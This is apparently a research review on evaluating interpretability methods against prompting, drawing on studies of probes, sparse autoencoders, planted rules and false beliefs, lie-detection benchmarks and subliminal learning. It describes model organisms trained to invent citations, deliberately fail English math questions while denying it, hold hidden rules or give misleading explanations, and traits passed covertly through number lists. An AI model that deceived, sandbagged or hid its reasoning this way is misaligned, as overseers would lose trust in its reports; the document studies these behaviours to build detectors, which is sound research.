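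Training the verbalizer on the invented facts raised its scores. LIT then averaged 24% when the subject model had also been trained on the facts and 27% when it had not. In the second case, the verbalizer's answers came from its own training rather than from the subject model, and this was probably true to a large extent in the first case too.

These experiments support both the argument about labels and a rival to it. The original questions could be answered from the text, so a text-only control did as well as the internal methods, as we would expect if the argument is right. But the internal methods also failed to recover the invented facts, which were unavailable to the control. A linear probe did little better than LIT, averaging 25% on questions with up to ten possible answers. It was trained on only 160 people, so the experiment doesn't show how much a probe with more data could find.

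### Known and unknown concepts

AxBench and similar results discouraged work on sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give them lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, replied that the negative results all came from tasks that start with a concept the researcher has already named, as detection and steering do. They argue that autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

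One of their examples is a search for what makes people click on headlines, with no list of concepts supplied. The researchers train an autoencoder on vector representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. This internal method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model to propose explanations directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

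Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer the question. The concept may be entirely familiar once the autoencoder has identified it, as surprise is in their example. They also define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, and they again rely on a language model to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

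Suppose a feature responds to headlines that an editor wrote in a hurry, by picking up small habits of phrasing that readers don't notice. It might predict clicks well, but the language model would probably describe it as something else, such as "short questions", and the researchers would then test that description. So discovery still tends to lose concepts that nobody can recognize from the text, even though it can add ones that nobody thought to label.

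### Are the internal methods simply weak?

A simpler explanation for prompting's good results is that the internal methods don't work very well. There is good evidence of this for sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests them on synthetic activations whose true features are known, so the results don't depend on readers' labels. Probes trained on those activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

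Peng and colleagues also describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks. In it, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features never beat classifiers trained directly on activations, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. This is partly because an autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly and loses some information.

Linear probes were the stronger method in both comparisons, so weakness is a poor explanation when they only tie with prompting. In AxBench, they matched or beat a capable outside judge on most tasks while using the activations of much smaller models. Ties more likely occur because the text makes the answer easy to detect with either method.

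A large advantage for probes can be just as misleading. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank passages by how closely they paralleled a given passage. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match comes first. On rhetorical parallels within a sermon, probes on a small Llama model scored 0.93, while the prompted Llama models scored 0.17 to 0.18.

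The distance between passages could explain that result, even if the model has no knowledge that it can't express. Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, and a control that used only distance scored 0.98. The prompted models could not use distance because the researchers had shuffled the candidates in the prompts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the prompted task, so capable models could recognize the parallels without it.

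On parallels between whole stories, probing and prompting Llama both scored about 0.35, while the two larger models scored 0.82. The parallels could be judged from the text, but the probes could not decode them from a small model's activations.

### Testing the gap concept by concept

A direct test would take many concepts, from ones that are obvious in text to ones that no reader can see, with true labels for all of them. For each concept, researchers would measure how well an independent reader judges it, how well the subject model answers when asked, and how well a probe detects it. They would then compare judgeability with

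gap = probe score − prompting score

If labeling by readers favors prompting, the internal methods' lead over prompting should grow as judgeability falls. If the internal methods are simply weak, that lead should stay near zero or negative at every level of judgeability. With the invented numbers used earlier for the selection effect, the lead would grow by about 6 points for each standard deviation drop in judgeability. About 50 concepts spread over the whole range would be enough to detect that slope.

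The reader who measures judgeability must be different from the prompted detector. If one judge did both jobs, any concept it happened to do badly on would get both a low judgeability score and a large gap, and this alone would produce the predicted slope.

The test also needs to offset the advantage the probe gets from its training labels. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) has a suitable design, in which the prompted model sees up to 32 labeled examples. The paper also trains a second classifier on the probe's output and the model's own answer. If this classifier predicts no better than the answer alone, the probe has not improved the prediction.

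Nobody appears to have published the full test. Hazenoot and colleagues come closest, comparing probes with the subject models' own answers on three expert-labeled themes. The first two score columns in the table are averages over their four subject models.

| Theme | Model's own answer | Probe | Text embedding, trained on labels | Word counts, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.954 |
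| Social | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.943 |
| Governance | 0.842 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.894 |

The probe leads the prompt by about 1 point on the environmental theme and by 7 to 8 points on the social and governance themes. The argument predicts this pattern if those two themes are harder to judge from text. The models' own answers cover 500 sentences and the other results cover 2,000, but on the same 500 sentences the probe still led in all 12 comparisons, by 0.046 on average.

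In Hazenoot and colleagues' study, the text-embedding classifier, their text-only control, did as well as the probe on all three themes. Even word counts beat the models' own answers on the social and governance themes. The detectors that did best on those two themes had all learned from the experts' labels, and they probably learned where the experts drew the line. These results suggest a different explanation from that of Hazenoot and colleagues, who conclude that activations contain information that the models leave out of their answers.

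The size of the subject model fits this reading. Gemma 4 31B, by far the largest of the four, gave the least accurate answers on both harder themes, whereas weak reading ability would more likely have lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter models. With 100 labels, the probe matched the accuracy of the model's own answer in 8 of the 12 comparisons, and with 250 labels it did so in 11.

Other results suggest that the gap between prompting and internal methods may widen less than the argument needs as concepts become harder to judge. *PoolBench* (2026) reports probe scores for each concept in three models. The probes were nearly perfect on concepts marked by vocabulary or register, such as formal style, but close to chance on hard syntactic ones. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better on the hard concepts. If probes fail on many of the concepts that readers find difficult, the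 gap will not widen much.

*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports mixed results even for a single concept, whether a document is relevant to a search query. In some comparisons, probes agreed with human labels better than the models' written judgments did, but the written judgments sometimes captured distinctions that a single-layer probe missed.

Researchers could run part of the test on AxBench, which has about 2,000 concepts and published data. They would need a new independent reader and Gemma's own answers. They would also need negatives written by the same model as the positives, so that style no longer reveals the label. But nearly all of AxBench's concepts are easy to judge, so the result would cover only the easy end of the range. For concepts that are hard to judge, the labels would have to come from something other than a reader.

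## Labels fixed by training a model to have a hidden rule or belief

Researchers can get labels without a reader by training a model to have the property they want to detect. They fine-tune the model on a rule or fact they chose, so they already know the right answer. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. For example, Cywiński and colleagues trained Gemma models to assume a user's gender.

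This approach works best for rules, because researchers can check whether a model follows a rule by comparing its decisions with those the rule dictates. Beliefs are harder to check, because a model that states a planted fact may only be repeating it. Researchers have to confirm that the model believes the fact, usually by reading what it writes.

### A hidden rule for buying cars

*Pando* fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some copies decide whether to buy a car, some whether to watch a film, and some whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each copy's rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. With a tree that uses price and condition, a copy might answer yes for used cars under $50,000 and new cars over $55,000.

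The researchers trained each copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if its decisions matched the tree's on more than 95% of a separate set of inputs. They trained replacements for the copies that failed, about one in ten. This filter only compares the copy's yes-or-no answers with the tree's, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reader could have recognized the rule.

A car's description alone isn't enough to predict whether a particular copy of the model would buy it, because a copy with a different decision tree may decide the opposite. Activations can therefore add information that the description lacks.

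The task was to predict a copy's decisions from a few examples. For each method, GPT-5.1 guessed the rule from the copy's decisions on ten random inputs and the method's own extra information. A baseline used only the ten decisions. GPT-4.1 then applied each guessed rule to 90 other inputs.

To prompt the subject model for its reason, the researchers started its reply with its own decision and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens. What it wrote depended on its training. A third of the copies had learned to state their true rule, a third only to answer yes or no, and a third to state a false rule taken from a second tree that used none of the same fields. The researchers could therefore control whether the rule was verbalizable without changing the kind of rule.

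### Truthful and misleading explanations

The best internal method was relevance patching, which takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and works backward through the network, dividing the credit for that difference among the input tokens. The total for each field's tokens indicates how much the field mattered. For one car shown to a copy that bought only used cars, condition got the most credit (7.85), followed by price (6.82), with color last (0.91). A simpler method, the plain gradient, measures how much the yes–no difference would change if each token's vector changed slightly.

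The table gives the percentage of decisions that each method predicted correctly. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how internal features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
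|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| None (baseline) | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Relevance patching scored about the same regardless of what the copies had learned to say about themselves. Asking for the reason was the best method when the reason given was true, but scored below the baseline when it was false. Its 2.4-point lead among truthful copies could be due to chance, but its 5.6-point deficit among misleading copies is much less likely to be.

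The choice of test cases can therefore decide which method ranks higher. In a benchmark that mixed truthful and misleading copies, asking would beat relevance patching if more than 70% of the copies were truthful. Labeling by readers probably favors concepts that models can state truthfully, so it would push a benchmark toward a higher share of truthful copies.

False explanations lowered performance by only 2 points compared with no explanation. GPT-5.1 could check each stated reason against the ten decisions, and a rule based on the wrong fields will usually contradict some of them. The false explanations still misled it somewhat, as it named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

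One control used neither activations nor explanations. It generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten decisions, and took a vote among the rest. It scored 78.5% on the misleading copies, practically the same as relevance patching, but trailed it by about 3 points on the other copies. The control assumes that the rule is a tree with at most four fields, an advantage real investigators seldom have. But its results show that the ten decisions contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so a better reader might narrow relevance patching's lead over the baseline.

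### What the internal methods picked up

The other internal methods (the logit lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing) never beat the baseline by more than half a point and several times fell below it. So removing the advantage that readable labels give prompting doesn't guarantee that internal methods will outperform it.

These scores depend partly on how well GPT-5.1 could use each tool's output. *Pando* also includes a test without GPT-5.1, on 80 of the car-buying copies that gave no explanations. For each field, it measures how well a tool's scores separated copies whose rule used the field from copies whose rule didn't. Relevance patching and the plain gradient had an AUROC above 0.79 for all ten fields. The autoencoder methods averaged 0.50 to 0.51, about what random guessing would give.

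The autoencoder found features related to cars, but a feature for BMWs responds when the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. The logit lens had a similar problem. The field being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores, while whether the rule used that field accounted for only about 2%. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field accounted for 56%. The methods that failed were mostly detecting what the text was about, which a reader could see without them.

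The autoencoder may have been at a disadvantage, because other researchers had trained it on the original Gemma and not on the fine-tuned copies. A language model had also written the descriptions of its features, so it could have had the same naming problem as AxBench. However, trying several ways of selecting features had little effect on the results. An AI agent also tested 78 variants of the whole procedure over about 25 hours. The best variant beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points and used no new kind of internal signal.

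The experiment tests even the winning methods only on artificial rules in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Every field that can matter appears by name in the input, which suits methods that assign credit to input tokens, but a hidden goal in a deployed model might not correspond to any particular word. The main comparison also leaves out linear probes and reading vectors, the methods that did best at detection in AxBench.

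The rules are also hidden only from an investigator with few examples. With three decisions, relevance patching beat the baseline by about 10 points on copies without truthful explanations, and the gap narrowed with more decisions. Anyone who could query a copy thousands of times could probably work out its tree from the answers alone.

### Why beliefs are harder to plant

A rule in *Pando* covers one kind of decision, but a belief should affect everything it bears on, including tasks its designers never considered. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, might keep its old belief and lie, or might learn the sentence as a reflex, with no belief involved.

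Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a false fact can be planted in a model. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true. They planted 24 such facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

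They then tested whether the model did more than repeat the planted facts. They asked for the code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the planted temperature. They also told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue with it. Most of the planted facts passed these tests, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A simple label of "believes it" or "doesn't believe it" would be wrong in one of those contexts.

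This step again depends on judgment, because a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, decided whether each answer fit the planted fact or the true one. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers. It is easy to tell from an oven program's code whether it uses 450°F, but answers that show subtler effects of a belief are more likely to be ambiguous and therefore left out.

Probing the activations doesn't establish whether the model believes the planted facts either. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the planted facts as true. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, probes also trained on planted facts learned to distinguish most of the false ones from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. These probes may have detected a trace of the generated documents' style rather than disbelief, since the documents used more words expressing surprise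 than normal web text does.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back.

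They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, which raised the rate further. As they acknowledge, this reward also made the measure harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. They therefore used a method related to the logit lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the activations. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. This is useful evidence, but a dataset that admitted only beliefs confirmed in this way would have the opposite bias from a reader-labeled one, because every belief in it would be decodable by at least one internal method.

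### Models that write down their secret

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Did you lie?*, the clearest example of how confirming a model's beliefs can favor one kind of lie detector. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires models whose beliefs are known. The researchers surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

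The researchers therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One type makes up citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another deliberately gets math questions wrong if they are in English. Both Qwen versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the new models discuss the secret in this reasoning but deny it in the answer. To confirm that a model held the belief, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of it.

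The study tested four detectors. The first was an outside judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the subject model's reasoning and answer. The second was a new type of probe that used the subject model's activations from when it answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The third was an older probe that averaged its score over the original answer. The fourth method asked the subject model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies.

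The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models, the judge scored 0.82, the follow-up probe 0.65, the older probe 0.52 and the unrelated questions 0.50. On lies told because a prompt had encouraged them, the two probes and the unrelated questions had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. Part of their lower accuracy on the trained models comes from badly placed cut-offs. The older probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on those models, the same as the follow-up probe, and AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

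*Did you lie?* describes the judge's strong result as "partly an artefact of selection". The judge looks for signs of the belief in the reasoning, and the researchers had kept only responses in which such signs were clear. The judge had an advantage even before this filtering, because the researchers had generated the training examples by prompting the original Qwen models to reason explicitly about the secret.

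An invented example shows how much such a filter could affect a benchmark score. Suppose the judge catches 70% of the lies that show in the reasoning and correctly clears 94% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Suppose also that a quarter of all lies leave no sign in the reasoning and the judge misses every one. It would then catch only 52.5% of all lies, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.73. With the filter, the benchmark score would still be 0.82.

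The set of prompted lies consists of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers included a question only if the subject model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise a wrong answer might be a mistake rather than a lie. The set therefore excludes any fact that the model has learned but can't state when asked.

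On these prompted lies, the judge did very well with most models that write out their reasoning, and poorly with older models that don't. For Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.53 and the older probe 0.84. Without the reasoning, the judge had little way to tell whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. The probe may have done better by detecting the instruction to lie, because the model's activations presumably reflected the prompt that encouraged lying, which the judge didn't see. Its higher score therefore may not show that activations reveal something the text doesn't.

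### Confirming a hidden belief is already detecting it

To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first find out what the model believes, and any method for doing so is itself a kind of lie detector. *Did you lie?* points out that researchers are therefore limited to lies that are detectable in at least some setting. The way they confirm the belief determines which detector benefits.

| How researchers confirm a belief | Beliefs that enter the dataset | Detector likely to benefit |
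|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | Those it writes down | A judge that reads the reasoning |
| Asking under a neutral prompt | Those it can state | Asking the subject model |
| Reading activations | Those the chosen method can decode | Probes and similar methods |
| Testing behavior on other tasks | Those that affect the chosen tasks | A judge that sees those tasks |

Other detectors might benefit too, if a belief that one method can detect tends to be easier for the rest to detect. *Did you lie?* leaves this open. If it is true, even a fair comparison between detectors would make all of them look better than they are.

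Asking the model can also produce false positives. When Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, was asked about hidden behaviors such as inventing citations or promoting itself, 17.5% to 20% of the questions produced a confession. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had already described several related obstacles in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

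A false statement is weak evidence of deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting to a trigger without aiming to mislead her. A model may also be role-playing. In one honesty benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent and that the president is asking about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its denial as a scene from a novel, including a description of its own posture.

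A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept calling itself Qwen under ordinary questioning and changed its answer only after extensive interrogation or prompts resembling jailbreaks. They think it had probably adopted the new identity sincerely. If so, it would be wrong to label its answer a lie, even though it answers differently without the prompt.

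The researchers considered five workarounds, and none removes the need to establish what the model believes. Detecting any statement the model knows to be false avoids the question of intent, but still requires showing that the model knows. They argue that labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for current models, but these labels can't distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that only detects deception the model has written down. If researchers train a known belief into a model, they still have to run the same checks as for a belief they didn't train in.

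Studying deception in real use gives researchers actions to examine as well as words, but also more possible explanations for each action. A detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could confirm it without reliable examples.

They also propose a test that needs no label for individual statements. Two models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and only one of them has a lie detector. If the detector works and the players are otherwise equally good, the player with the detector should win more than half the games. Current models may be unable to lie well without writing out their plans, so the detector would also have to beat a judge that reads those plans.

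### Testing beliefs on other tasks

Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts, such as a belief about the user's gender. To translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, the model has to choose between *je suis allé* for a man and *je suis allée* for a woman.

Translation works well for this because the model's aim is clear. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer infer the third. With language models, the desire is often as uncertain as the belief. But a model translating a sentence is presumably trying to get the grammar right, so its choice of ending is some evidence of what it believes.

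*Did you lie?* tested its gender models on translations and other tasks from outside the training data. The models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to believe the user was male acted on that belief in 49% of cases. Another earlier model was supposed to believe the user was female but assumed the user was male in 23% of cases. Scores don't need to reach 100%, because a model can often give a good answer without using the belief. The new math models discussed their plan to underperform on 94% of unfamiliar math problems.

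The 94% for math still counts what the models wrote while reasoning, and the gender results include cases where the assumption appeared only in that reasoning. A stricter test would count only the endings in the final translation, which a simple program could check. It would also have to include both the male and female versions, because a model with no information about the user may default to the masculine form.

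These tests don't label individual responses. A model that uses feminine endings in 78% of translations probably has some belief about the user, but that belief may not have been active when the model denied knowing the user's gender.

Even so, this is the most promising way to confirm a belief without favoring a detector, because researchers can confirm it on one set of texts and test detectors on another. They could train many models, half to assume a man and half to assume a woman, and keep those whose translations use the right endings. They could then collect the models' refusals, without any written reasoning, and compare an outside judge with a probe. The judge should do little better than guessing, since a bare refusal doesn't reveal the belief. The probe would have to work on models left out of its training, since otherwise it could learn to recognize individual models instead of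 the belief.

This design would still miss beliefs that affect none of the chosen tasks. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior. On that view, a belief that never affected behavior would hardly count as one, so the design may exclude few beliefs in principle. But researchers can test only the effects they think of, and they thought of French grammar because they already knew which belief they had planted.

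## Labels from records, outcomes, hidden context and activations

Planted rules and beliefs exist only in models that researchers have altered. For ordinary models, a label can come from a record, a later event, the prompt that produced a text, or the model's own activations. None of these labels requires a reader to recognize the concept, though a reader may still be able to guess it.

### Records: sex in photographs of the retina

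In 2018, Poplin and colleagues used labels from patients' records to train a neural network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The network reached an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists study such photographs for signs of disease, but *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they can't tell a patient's sex from them any better than chance. If specialists had supplied the labels, the concept would have failed any agreement cutoff.

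Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. Later studies confirmed the effect but got lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used 175,825 photographs. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, reports that it achieved an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.80 in a more varied group of patients.

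Researchers have since put part of the difference into words. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas have a more oval optic disc and higher green and blue intensities, and one artery runs closer to the center of vision. A formula combining such measurements reached an AUROC of 0.779 in young adults. Someone who knows the formula and takes the measurements can therefore partly judge the concept.

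This example supports only part of the argument about language models. Labels from records made it possible to include a concept that readers would have excluded, and a trained system could detect it. But the system learned from the photographs themselves, so it corresponds to a text-only control, not a probe.

### Records: facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used records to test whether language models know more facts than they express. Their roughly 1,700 questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, a model wrote 1,000 answers, and the researchers added the correct one if it was missing. A language model judge then compared each answer with the record. The judge had to recognize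 different names for the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", but it didn't have to know the fact.

The score, K, is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

K is similar to AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

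| Answer | Correct? | Chance of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True) is the probability that the model writes "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, so it is a form of prompting. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. P(True) fails to score the correct answer higher in three of them, including one where "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, although it gives even its highest-scoring answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

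Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on four kinds of fact, and in all 12 combinations the probe had a higher average K than any external measure (one based on the model's output probabilities). In relative terms, the probe's K was on average 57% higher than the best external measure's for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

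Some features of the design favor the probe. It learned from labeled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external measures had no training. The researchers also dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, and counting those as perfect scores for every method would have narrowed the gap. Finally, external measures that rank answers by their probability of being written will almost always give a low rank to an answer the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. This problem doesn't affect P(True), which was the best external measure in every combination.

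### How much of the knowledge is really hidden

A follow-up, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), found a much smaller gap in a different task. Models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, so the construction of each problem determined its label. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964.

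Without a probe or any training, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.887. But even the invalid ones scored on the "yes" side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities. However, a bad cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Villuri and colleagues also test whether a conclusion follows, which can be worked out from the premises, while Gekhman and colleagues test facts a model must have stored, such as who makes a bus. Labels from records therefore seem to favor probes when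 a model has stored a fact but has trouble retrieving it.

A reader could look up most of these facts, as with the basketball players, so a probe that beats the subject model's own answers doesn't show that the concept is unavailable to an outside judge.

### Outcomes: whether the answer proves right

A label can also come from what happens after a model answers, such as whether its forecast comes true or its program passes its tests. As with the hidden rules in *Pando*, the label depends partly on the model's weights, so activations can add information that isn't in the question.

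Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with stated confidence on questions about news events. The two had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to make forecasts. On two general-purpose models, the probe ranked forecasts better, with AUROCs of 0.768 versus 0.669 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 versus 0.691 on GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers then removed responses whose reasoning included the model's answer or confidence. The probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher on GLM-4.5-Air, but the difference of 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash could be due to chance.

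Probes had a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When the forecaster's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time. The average mismatch was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. But the probe had been trained on outcomes, and nobody had used outcomes to correct the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made that correction in a separate test on math problems. For one of the two models, the corrected confidence had a slightly smaller mismatch (0.125) than the probe (0.143), although the probe was still better at ranking.

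Training can also teach a model to verbalize a probe's estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to state the confidence that a probe had assigned to their earlier answers. Afterwards, the models stated well-calibrated confidence without the probe. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned models could detect errors that a model made consistently.

### Guessing outcomes without activations

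A reader who can't solve a problem may still guess whether a model will solve it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's solutions fail more often when they are long or written with low confidence. Question difficulty also matters. Activations from early in the reasoning added little beyond these three factors when the comparison covered different questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty can't help because it is the same for both answers.

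Code has similar clues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts, before the model has written any code, whether its program will pass the tests. Prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance, so the paper removes its linear effect from the activations. The natural prompting baseline for code is to show the model its finished program and ask whether it is correct, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does.

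Visible features of an answer can be enough to outperform a probe. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of checking them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed visibly, by writing fragments.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger control. They trained probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, one using Llama's own activations and others using the activations of different models reading the same question. The other models' activations usually worked about as well. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe that detects whether another model, such as Gemma, will succeed can also predict Llama's success.

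The researchers then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on math. This test probably exaggerates the advantage, because any sign of the other model's success points to the wrong answer on these questions. But the same would be true for math, so the difference between facts and math is still informative. It also fits Gekhman and colleagues' large gap on stored facts and Villuri and colleagues' small one on logic.

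### Hidden context: what the judge is not told

Experimenters can label a text by the instruction that produced it and hide that instruction from the judge. The weather reports written with a secret number in mind were an imaginary example, but Cloud and colleagues discovered a real case in 2025, called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a setup in which a "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues a list of numbers. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on many such lists. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats, even though the lists never mention them. The label, cat or no cat, is certain because the experimenter wrote the teacher's instructions.

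Prompted models do badly on these lists. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues tried language-model judges and also put many of the lists into a model's prompt as examples, but neither method identified the trait. Some researchers also deliberately remove text with recognizable clues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a filter in which Claude Haiku 4.5 looks for numbers that might suggest cats, such as 9 for nine lives or 24 for whiskers. This reverses the usual selection effect, because the filter removes any text that a model can judge by reading it. Prompting would do badly on a benchmark built this way, whatever the activations contain.

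### A third way to detect a hidden instruction

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, found the trait without asking a model or probing its activations. The method uses a base model, one that hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. Amram put a description of an owl-loving assistant before a list of numbers, recorded how probable the base model found the list, and did the same with a train-loving assistant:

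evidence for owls = log P(list | owl description) − log P(list | train description)

One list gave an AUROC of only 0.62, but adding up the evidence from 30 lists raised it to 0.96. Adding up prompted classifiers' scores over the same 30 lists gave 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for the model that wrote the lists.

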